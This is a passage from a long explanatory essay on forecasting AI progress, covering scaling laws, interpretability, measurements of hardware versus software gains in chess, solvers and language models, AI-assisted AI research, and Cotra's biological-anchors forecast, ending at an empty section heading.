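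A large language model is trained by the same rule, with billions of weights and with ordinary text as its examples. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The error is large if it gave a low probability to the token that actually follows. Grammar is enough to guess some tokens, but others are easy to guess only for a reader who knows the facts or can follow the argument, so training favours weights that make the network do something similar.

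Gradient descent needs far less computing than evolution because it calculates which way to adjust every weight at once, whereas natural selection acts only on how well whole animals do. The training text also helps, because people wrote it and it already contains the results of a great deal of human thought. The developers did not have to understand that thought, but the method depends on many people having done it. The developers do have to know which network designs train well, which text to use and how much to adjust the weights at each step.

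### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs. He wrote that this helps at first but then stops helping, and that a more general method that uses growing computing power outperforms it in the long run. He considered search and learning the two methods that can use unlimited computing power, and he attributed their success to the falling price of computation.

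Sutton's examples cover four fields. In chess, Deep Blue's deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves had similar success in Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Researchers once wrote vision programs to find edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn their own features have replaced those programs.

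Sutton's lesson is close to Moravec's claim that computing power sets the pace of progress, and it has 20 more years of evidence behind it. But Sutton chose fields in which general methods had already proved better, and even there people supplied some knowledge. Deep Blue scored positions partly by rules that its programmers and chess experts had worked out. Convolution builds in the knowledge that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in an image. Sutton allows for such exceptions when he says that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity. Researchers who follow this advice know what kind of idea to look for, but they still have to find one.

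### Scaling laws

Researchers can measure how much a language model gains from more computing. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, measured as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A and B set how much limited model size and limited data add to the loss, and α and β set how quickly those additions shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that remains when N and D are infinite. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains E as the entropy of natural text. Even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word, because several could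 sensibly follow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 20 for each parameter. With N = 7 × 10^10 and D = 1.4 × 10^12, the formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974.

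A loss of 1.974 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%. At the floor of 1.817, that probability would be 16%. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, here about 6 × 10^23. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need 100 times as much computing and have a predicted loss of 1.886. The hundredfold increase in computing would therefore cut the avoidable part of the loss by a little over half, from 0.157 to 0.069.

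The numbers in the formula are less certain than they look. Hoffmann and colleagues originally published a floor of 1.69, and their fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that stopped too early. With the original numbers, Chinchilla's avoidable loss would be 0.23 instead of 0.16. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which examines how hard such laws are to estimate, describes the usual precaution of starting the program from every point on a grid (4,500 points in the original case) and keeping the best result.

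The formula itself may also need to change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative whose error in predicting larger models was about a third of the older formula's in one set of training runs, although the two did almost equally well on the most distant predictions.

Researchers therefore have the kind of graph for learning from data that Kurzweil lacked for brain science, a plot of a measured result against computing. It doesn't show where human-level AI lies, because nobody knows what loss a model needs to run a company or discover a theorem. Researchers also can't tell from the drop in loss from 1.974 to 1.886 which new abilities come with it.

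Some abilities might also be impossible to reach by scaling. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that if a task requires a loss below the floor, the only remedy is to redefine the task. This matters most where the right answer depends on somebody's unstated preferences. It matters less for proofs and programs, because a model can write a correct one without predicting any particular wording.

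### Which ideas were necessary

Today's systems depend on several inventions besides fast computers. Backpropagation makes gradient descent fast enough to train large networks. Convolution made image recognition practical. Attention, the central operation of the transformer, lets a network calculate how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and combine information from those tokens accordingly. In training from feedback, which comes last, people or automatic tests score the model's answers, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

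Researchers found the older ideas without fast hardware, but faster hardware made them useful. Paul Werbos described backpropagation for neural networks in the 1970s, and convolutional networks date from the 1980s. They became dominant only after 2012, when a convolutional network trained on two graphics cards won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2006) had already noticed the same pattern in other methods. He saw few if any fundamental new algorithms behind the practical progress of the 1990s and 2000s, and credited much of it to hardware, which was getting about 1,000 times faster per euro each decade.

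Slow computers made the newer ideas harder to find. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, estimates that training the larger of its two main models took 2.3 × 10^19 operations. A 1-MIPS computer of the kind AI researchers used in 1990 would have needed about 700,000 years. Someone could have written down the transformer's equations in 1990, but would have had no practical way to learn that they worked better than the alternatives. Training from feedback has a similar history. The principle of learning from rewards is old, but scoring a language model's answers is pointless until the model can write answers worth comparing.

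This supports Moravec's view that hardware leads to software, at least for the later ideas, and McCarthy's view that speed alone was not enough. In 2006 Schmidhuber considered LSTM the most powerful type of recurrent network for many applications, but language researchers later abandoned recurrent networks for transformers. How much such improvements in methods matter compared with faster hardware is a separate question.

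### Understanding the method and understanding the result

In 2010, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár asked in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, or consist of many special tricks. They reasoned that if the principles are simple, human-level AI should come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and people may be able to understand the result. If many tricks are needed, AI should develop gradually and its workings should be opaque. They thought the evidence slightly favoured simple principles, partly because brain size correlates with intelligence across species, which suggests that evolution may have made animals smarter by adding more of the same kind of brain tissue.

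Machine learning uses a simple, general method, and networks improve when developers scale it up. But progress has been gradual. The trained networks are also opaque, because developers can know how to train a network without knowing how the trained network works.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described how building AI differs from writing ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers choose the network's basic design, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Training then produces the mechanisms that do the thinking, which developers understand poorly. He compared this to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but not the exact shape.

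Wolfram writes in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that engineers have learned an immense amount about building neural networks, but that nobody really knows why they work. Theorists have begun to explain why. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) tries to use properties of text to calculate how fast a model improves with more data. One such property is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict given more of the preceding text.

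Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain how they worked. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the example of steam engines, which were in use long before thermodynamics explained them. So Allen and Greaves were wrong to treat a prior understanding of cognition as a requirement for smarter software in general. They could still be right about any abilities that training fails to produce.

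### What learned systems do and how much developers can explain

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. In September, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. Newer systems are considerably stronger, and they help build their successors. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduced a critic's list of concerns about Anthropic, including that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

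Nobody programmed these abilities step by step, and developers can explain only fragments of them. The field that tries to explain them is called mechanistic interpretability. Early researchers looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The researchers then found ways to identify combinations of neurons, called features, that matched clearer concepts. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so this was perhaps 3% of the total.

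Researchers have also traced how some features lead to others. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Amodei expected a model to contain millions of such circuits, but people had traced only a small number by hand. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027. Amodei thought a dependable "MRI for AI" would probably exist within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful AI would arrive first.

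The feature maps then proved disappointing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same AI got different results. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now judges its work by whether it helps with testable safety problems in current models.

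In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire offered a more hopeful result, arguing that single neurons are much easier to understand than the field had believed. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. Some people compared the work with the paper that introduced the transformer, while some interpretability researchers called it fine. Mowshowitz considered it an important advance but did not think it meant interpretability would soon be solved.

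Even if the 90% figure holds up, a list of what each neuron does doesn't explain how the neurons prove a theorem together. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with the fly's connectome. Josh Batson of Anthropic made a similar comparison in Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*, calling his work a "biological type of analysis" unlike mathematics or physics. The makers of these systems still can't say in detail how the systems think, even though they can record every signal inside them and repeat any experiment exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

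### What scaling may still lack

Some prominent researchers, including Sutton himself, doubt that larger networks and more data will be enough. In a September 2025 interview, Sutton argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and learns from the result. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, said in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do and that the field needed new research ideas again. The economist Brad DeLong accepts that Sutton's lesson has held for the past 70 years, but asks in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) which problems it covers and what tools people will need for the rest.

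These critics want a better way for machines to learn. They don't say that people must first understand human thought, so their objection is closer to McCarthy's point about missing ideas than to Allen and Greaves's. If they are right, a forecaster can't get a date from the scaling laws, because those laws describe the current method.

Developers have already found ways around some of the limits that critics describe. Training from feedback partly answers Sutton, since a model whose weights are adjusted after its program fails a test is learning from the results of its actions, although only during training. The contest results of 2025 also count against the idea that models merely repeat their training text, because the problems were new. But contests have clear rules and answers that a judge can check, which makes them a favourable case, as chess was for Moravec. Sutskever complained that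 models do much better on such tests than in ordinary work. Anthropic's figure of 26% is more relevant to that complaint because it concerns AI development, which is real work with unclear goals and slow feedback, but it leaves people to lead nearly three quarters of the tasks.

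## How much of AI's progress came from hardware and how much from software

The leading AI systems needed both fast computers and new ideas, and researchers have tried to measure how much each contributed. One method is to run an old program on a modern computer and a modern program on an old one. The other is to gather results from many years and fit a formula in which performance depends on effective compute, which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a developer uses 1,000 times as many operations as in an earlier year, and better methods make each operation worth ten of the old ones, effective compute has grown 10,000-fold.

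Since the two factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit by counting doublings or powers of ten. In this example, computing contributes three powers of ten and software one, so software gets a quarter of the credit. The amount of computing can grow because it gets cheaper or because people spend more on it, and Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated only the fall in price.

### Chess programs on old and new computers

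Chess suits the first method because old programs still run and Elo ratings measure their strength on a standard scale. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points in a match, which is 64% for a lead of 100 and 91% for a lead of 400.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine. At about 68 MIPS, it still played at Kasparov's level of 2,850 points. An ordinary desktop computer from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS, so with this later software it could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him. Hippke concluded that better software had reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

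The reduction in computing power looks much larger when Stockfish is compared with Deep Blue itself, which Moravec rated at 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times what Stockfish needed. But Deep Blue won mainly by speed, so it is a poor guide to how efficient the software of 1997 could be. The Stockfish result also removes most of the support that the match gave to Moravec's brain estimate, since a program can evidently play as well as Kasparov with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power.

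Some improvements to a program help on any computer, while others help only on a fast one. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would tell them apart, and proposed two matches between an old chess engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on a computer of its own time, and the tester finds how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the tester finds how much computing power the old engine needs to match it. The first match measures improvements that help even on a slow machine, though it may understate what was possible, since most programmers stopped trying to improve engines for slow machines. The second also includes the gains from adapting to bigger machines.

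In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano later used Hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 computer championship. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing Fritz used. On modern hardware, the same computing would have cost far less than a thousandth as much. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and a factor of 1,000 is about ten, so software accounts for at most 36% of the combined doublings.

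Christiano got a different answer when he asked what it would take to reach the playing strength of 2015. Software seemed far more important by that measure, because more computing alone could not make the old programs play that well. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke estimated that doubling the computing added about 300 points on a very slow machine, but only about 30 after roughly ten doublings.

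Both answers can be right, depending on the level of performance being measured. Suppose an old chess program can never get beyond 3,000 points, and a new one reaches 2,500 points with a fiftieth of the computing the old one needs. Measured at 2,500 points, the gain from software is 50-fold. But no computer is fast enough to get the old program to 3,200 points, so at that level software gets all the credit. People who forecast human-level AI are closer to the second case, since they are asking about a level that no program has yet reached.

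Hippke (2021) then ran Rebel 6.0, a chess program from the 1990s, on a modern machine against a modern version of Stockfish (*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*). Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was much weaker but not by how much. Hippke also compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021, and found that the older one needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, the best desktop processors for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running the program, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three. Measured in rating points, hardware explained 30 to 50% of the improvement, depending on which rating list Hippke used. All the games were very short, so the shares might differ at tournament speed.

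Even a clean comparison leaves out the computing used to make the program. Programmers build endgame tables by exhaustive search and tune programs on huge numbers of games, and Christiano wanted to exclude any such knowledge that the old program's makers lacked the computing power to produce. One commenter gave a clearer example from Go. KataGo, a program that uses a trained neural network, plays at a strong amateur level on one ordinary processor with almost no search, while older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. That improvement depended on hardware as well as software, because nobody could have trained the network on the older machines.

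### Solvers and other algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was an early attempt at a broader comparison. It covered chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, some forms of machine learning, SAT solvers, and mixed integer programming. SAT solvers look for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Mixed integer programming looks for the best plan, such as a delivery schedule, when some quantities must be whole numbers. In many of these areas, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gain.

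Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, describe how Grace handled chess and Go. Grace used published results to estimate how much a program's strength improves when its speed doubles, then credited software with all the improvement that faster hardware did not explain, so any error in the hardware estimate also affects the software estimate. Grace also advised readers to treat the results as optimistic, since people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. AI Impacts reports that in machine learning, one of the weaker areas, gains in percentage accuracy had been shrinking steeply for decades, apart from some recent progress in vision. However, the figures stop in 2013, soon after neural networks began to win image recognition contests.

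Better software and better hardware contributed about equally to two decades of progress in SAT solving, according to an experiment described in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). In this "time leap" experiment, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran SAT solvers from 2019 on a computer from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems.

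For mixed integer programming, the answer depends heavily on the test problems. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of solvers from about 2001 and 2020 in which better algorithms made them 50 times as fast and better hardware another 20 times. Hernandez and Brown cite a benchmark on which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with the hardware held fixed. That compounds to several hundred thousand times as fast, compared with about 1,500 times from Moore's Law. The head of a company that sells one of the solvers designed and analyzed this benchmark, so he had a reason to choose problems that showed progress. But the 50-fold figure leaves out the most important advance, which was on problems that the old solvers could not finish, because nobody can calculate a speed ratio for those.

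Ho and colleagues also cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. For inputs of a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many had hardly improved. Fast progress in chess or SAT solving is therefore weak evidence about a problem that researchers have not yet learned to solve.

### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, applied the same idea to neural networks. They measured how many operations it took to train a network to the standard of AlexNet, which won the 2012 image recognition contest. A network met this standard when its five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the pictures. They trained public versions of later networks and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy.

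By 2019 the number of operations had fallen by a factor of 44, or one halving every 16 months. EfficientNet, the best network by this measure, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures than AlexNet and half as many operations for each pass. Moore's Law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper over those seven years. Software therefore improved faster than chips, but the factor of 44 is imprecise. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. Changing how the step size shrank during training also often altered a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

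Hernandez and Brown thought their method understated software's contribution, because it measures how much less computing it takes to repeat an old achievement and ignores the ideas that made the achievement possible. For example, they thought that simply enlarging a 2013 game-playing network until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much computing as AlphaGo used. The chess programs of 1995 present the same difficulty.

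They also calculated that effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by software efficiency, grew about 7.5 million-fold in the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Physical computing grew 300,000-fold and software efficiency about 25-fold, so software supplied a fifth of the growth, counted in doublings. Moore's Law, at one doubling every two years, accounts for only a factor of eight in the growth of physical computing. Most of the rest came from spending more money and using more processors at once. A forecaster who extended only the price of computing, as Moravec did, would have missed the two larger causes of progress, which were bigger budgets and, well behind them, better software.

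### Language models

For language models, Ho and colleagues used the second method. They collected the published scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the scaling law that relates a model's error to its number of parameters N and training tokens D. To represent better methods, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

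N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Here Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which researchers learned to make better use of parameters and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so if physical compute stays the same, effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every (ln 2)/(a + b) years.

The best fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Software progress at about this rate multiplies effective compute by 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Physical computing grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold in total. Measured in powers of ten, physical computing accounts for nearly 60% of that growth. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the effect of adding each factor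 in every possible order. This method attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to physical computing, depending on which models they compared.

Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, because that would require training a model with 2014 methods on an enormous modern budget. Developers adopted new methods and bought bigger machines at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models needed less data because they learned better or because their developers had chosen better text.

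### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to estimate the total gain from individual inventions. They trained small models with and without each invention and compared how much computing the models needed to reach the same error. Most of the inventions reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured a factor of only 7.9 when they used all the inventions at once. This total includes the switch from recurrent networks (LSTMs) to transformers. Including estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token still left the total below 100.

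That is far from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues propose that the gap arises because some inventions save more computing at larger scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformers improved faster as computing increased. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer, and at a higher level, 29 times as much. Extending the two trends to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

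Such a gain can grow without any new idea. Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed by a factor of 10 at a scale of 10^18 operations, and this factor grows tenfold whenever the scale grows 10,000-fold. At 10^22 operations, the method saves a factor of 100. Someone who tracks only the largest models will see software efficiency rise every year as those models grow, although nobody has invented anything since that method.

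By this reckoning, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352 at 2023 budgets. Another factor of 3.7 came from the discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. All other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied, these come to about 3,360, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The original estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger. Better data may explain some of the gap, but the original estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for the link between larger budgets and newer methods could reduce that estimate about tenfold.

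The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, against Chinchilla's 70 billion, and a small error in the slope of either curve would change the result a lot. Researchers have also spent far less effort learning to scale up LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The small-scale measurements are firmer, and they suggest that a decade of better methods brought only about a 20-fold gain at a budget of 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law would bring in the same time.

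In these results, the rate of software progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers in which only some of the parameters work on each token. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the first trend may be predicting gains that developers already have.

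The study covers only the first stage of training and stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of what developers have since done with training from feedback. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. However, these models need much more computing for every answer.

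### Shulman, Kosoy and Xu on adaptation to hardware

If many software gains appear only on large machines, better software may mostly follow from better hardware. Shulman took roughly this view in his exchange with Kosoy and Xu under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He accepted that the histories of computing and research labour can't settle the matter alone, because both grew together. He relied instead on experiments with old and new programs, tests of how models improve with size, and sudden changes such as the arrival of graphics cards that could do general calculations. He thought this evidence tended to show that hardware contributed more, particularly if its contribution includes software that researchers developed in response to new hardware.

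Kosoy did not see how this could be true, because old methods do so badly at modern tasks. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search method of traditional chess programs, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computing power, or whether earlier learning methods could match neural networks at recognising images.

Xu answered that a new method helps mainly by continuing to improve after the old one has stopped. He guessed that while both are still improving, the new one might be worth only about a factor of ten. He also expected the value of each operation, measured against the methods of 2020, to rise smoothly from year to year, so a forecaster could extend it like a hardware trend.

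Kosoy found this last step suspicious. If the methods of 2020 stop improving at some point, no realistic number of 2020 operations equals one operation with a later method, so the conversion rate is meaningless. She also saw no reason why a smooth relation between computing and performance should hold after a switch to a completely different kind of algorithm.

The later measurements fit Xu's description of the past fairly well. Better methods improved efficiency about 8-fold on small language models and, if the extrapolation is right, thousands of times on large ones. Chess fits his description less well. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that modern Stockfish beats old programs even with equal resources, except on old computers with too little memory to load it. The 50-fold saving at the 1995 level is also larger than Xu guessed, and it can't have come from adapting to machines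 that did not yet exist.

Kosoy's objection concerns the future, and the work of Gundlach and colleagues strengthens it. The conversion rate grows by 63% a year from one starting point and not at all from another, so a forecaster cannot safely extrapolate from it.

Even when a method works well only on large machines, somebody still has to think of it. The transformer suggests that this need not take long. The $1,200 graphics card of 2016, at its peak speed, could have done the 2.3 × 10^19 operations of the original training run in about 24 days. The transformer appeared in 2017, soon after ordinary researchers could afford to test it. Moravec would have predicted this, but it is a single case, and nobody can list the ideas that hardware has made testable but that people have not yet had.

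### AI that does AI research

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, made the same point as Moravec, that faster hardware leads to better software by letting researchers run more experiments. AI systems that do research link hardware to software more directly. A company can now use its processors to run models that write code, propose changes to a network and analyse the results, so the same machines that it uses for training also substitute for researchers' labour. If such a model finds a better training method, a study like Ho and colleagues' would count the gain as software, although the discovery depended on computing power.

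By a rough calculation, this kind of research would have to make software improve more than three times as fast, measured in doublings per year, to double the pace of progress. Suppose training budgets keep growing about fourfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues report for notable models, and software had been adding the 2.8-fold a year implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate. Effective compute would then grow about 12-fold a year. Doubling the pace means squaring that factor, to about 135. With budgets growing as before, software would have to supply a factor of about 33 a year instead of 2.8.

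AI may be a major cause of progress even if the pace stays steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow down without AI's help. Kurzweil gave Yudkowsky a similar answer about Moore's Law. To find out how much AI contributes, one would have to know how fast a company would have progressed without it. That can't be worked out from a count such as the 26% of Anthropic's development tasks that Claude reportedly leads.

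Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argued on its blog in 2018 that more machine intelligence might bring only modest gains in designing better machines. The best chess programs gained rating points at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, although computers and algorithms both improved exponentially. If a machine's ability to improve its successor grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, intelligence will grow only slightly faster than linearly. But the chess trend is linear partly because of the unit used. Every 400 points on the Elo scale multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains points steadily improves its odds exponentially. We can therefore infer little from chess about how fast AI research would speed up.

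### Whether experiments would run short of computing

AI systems doing research would still need computers for their experiments. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, making everything else instantaneous would only double its speed. The systems would also take up processors that could be running those experiments. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, however. Whitfill and Wu estimated in two ways whether labour can replace computing, and got opposite results.

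Gundlach and colleagues add a reason to expect a shortage. If the most valuable inventions show their full benefit only at large scale, a laboratory that can run only small experiments may overlook them. A method could even do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. Limits on chips or electricity would then slow the discovery of better software as well as the growth of hardware, no matter how many AI researchers a company could run.

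Gundlach and colleagues' own experiment suggests a partial way around this. They compared models of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and could see that transformers improve faster with more computing than LSTMs do. Researchers could test new ideas in the same way and save the large runs for the few that improve fastest with more computing. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which architecture had won, and they still could not say precisely how large its advantage was at full scale.

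## Forecasts that add software to the hardware trend, and how the dates have fared

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix Moravec's method. She kept the brain as a reference point but added the computation needed for training and the rate at which better methods reduce it. Her report, usually called "Bio Anchors" (for biological anchors), was probably the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s and the main target of Yudkowsky's essay.

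Cotra forecast "transformative AI" rather than human-level AI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined it as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Such software would probably have to be about as capable as people, but human-level AI could exist for some years before businesses used it widely enough to speed up growth that much.

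### The six anchors

Moravec had asked how fast a computer must run to match a brain, whereas Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train such a machine with the methods of 2020. Because nobody knew the answer, she made six estimates, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. The blogger Scott Alexander explains them in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long review of Cotra's report and the dispute it started.

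| Anchor | Training operations with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, feedback after minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback after hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
| One human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| The genome | 10^33 | 10% |

The first three rows start from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain. Cotra assumed that engineers would do ten times worse than evolution, which gives 10^16, and estimated that a network running at that speed would have about 10^15 parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. She then used scaling laws to estimate how much computation training would take. That depends on how long the network must act before its performance can be measured. Someone playing a slot machine learns the result in a second, while someone starting a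 company may wait ten years. Each step, from minutes to hours to years, multiplies the computation by 1,000.

The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs while growing up. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds of animal life by 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 operations per second for each. For the genome anchor, she treated the genome as a network with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters that gets feedback only after a long wait. She reasoned that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains, and that researchers might be able to do something similar.

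The highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest. The weights add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% is for the chance that none of the anchors is right.

### From the cost of training to a date

Cotra assumed that better methods halve the operations needed every two to three years and that the price of an operation halves every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a country's GDP.

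A simplified calculation uses the 10^33 anchor and sets both halving times at 2.5 years. A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so the training would have cost $10^16. By 2040 better methods and cheaper chips have each halved the cost eight times, together reducing it by a factor of 2^16 to about $150 billion. The largest budget by then is about $180 billion, so somebody can afford the training in 2040. Cotra's full model, which spreads each anchor over many orders of magnitude, gave a later median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

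Alexander changed several settings to values he preferred, and the median moved only to about 2065. Some of his changes, such as faster progress in methods, made the date earlier, while others, such as a maximum budget a tenth as large, made it later. Because these changes partly offset each other, the small net shift made the model look robust without showing that each setting mattered little on its own.

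### Thirty years of a brain

The lifetime anchor turns a brain estimate like Moravec's into a training cost. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does Moravec's 10^14 operations per second will have done

10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 operations

by the age of 30. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision of her forecast, made this calculation and compared it with the 3 × 10^23 operations that went into training GPT-3. Cotra's own figure is ten times higher because she used Carlsmith's 10^15.

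By Moravec's estimate, GPT-3's training in 2020 used as much computation as the brain performs in three human lifetimes, yet GPT-3 was far from human-level AI. Today's leading models have had much more training. Their developers rarely publish the figures, but a 100-day run on xAI's 2024 cluster at a third of its peak speed would take about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 3,000 lifetimes by Moravec's estimate. Even with Carlsmith's upper estimate for the brain, 10^17 operations per second, a lifetime comes to 10^26 operations, about a third of that run's total.

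One likely reason the lifetime anchor is too low is that evolution has already shaped the structure of a newborn's brain and the ways it learns. People may also learn from better material. The same commenter estimated that people outperform language models after taking in the equivalent of only a few billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the text the models receive, and thought this was partly because people learn simple things first. Another reader replied that the comparison leaves out what people see and hear. At a million bits a second, that comes to about 10^15 bits over 30 years, far more than any language model of the time had received. Whichever of them is right, a learning machine can use more computing than a brain does in a lifetime and still learn less.

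### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

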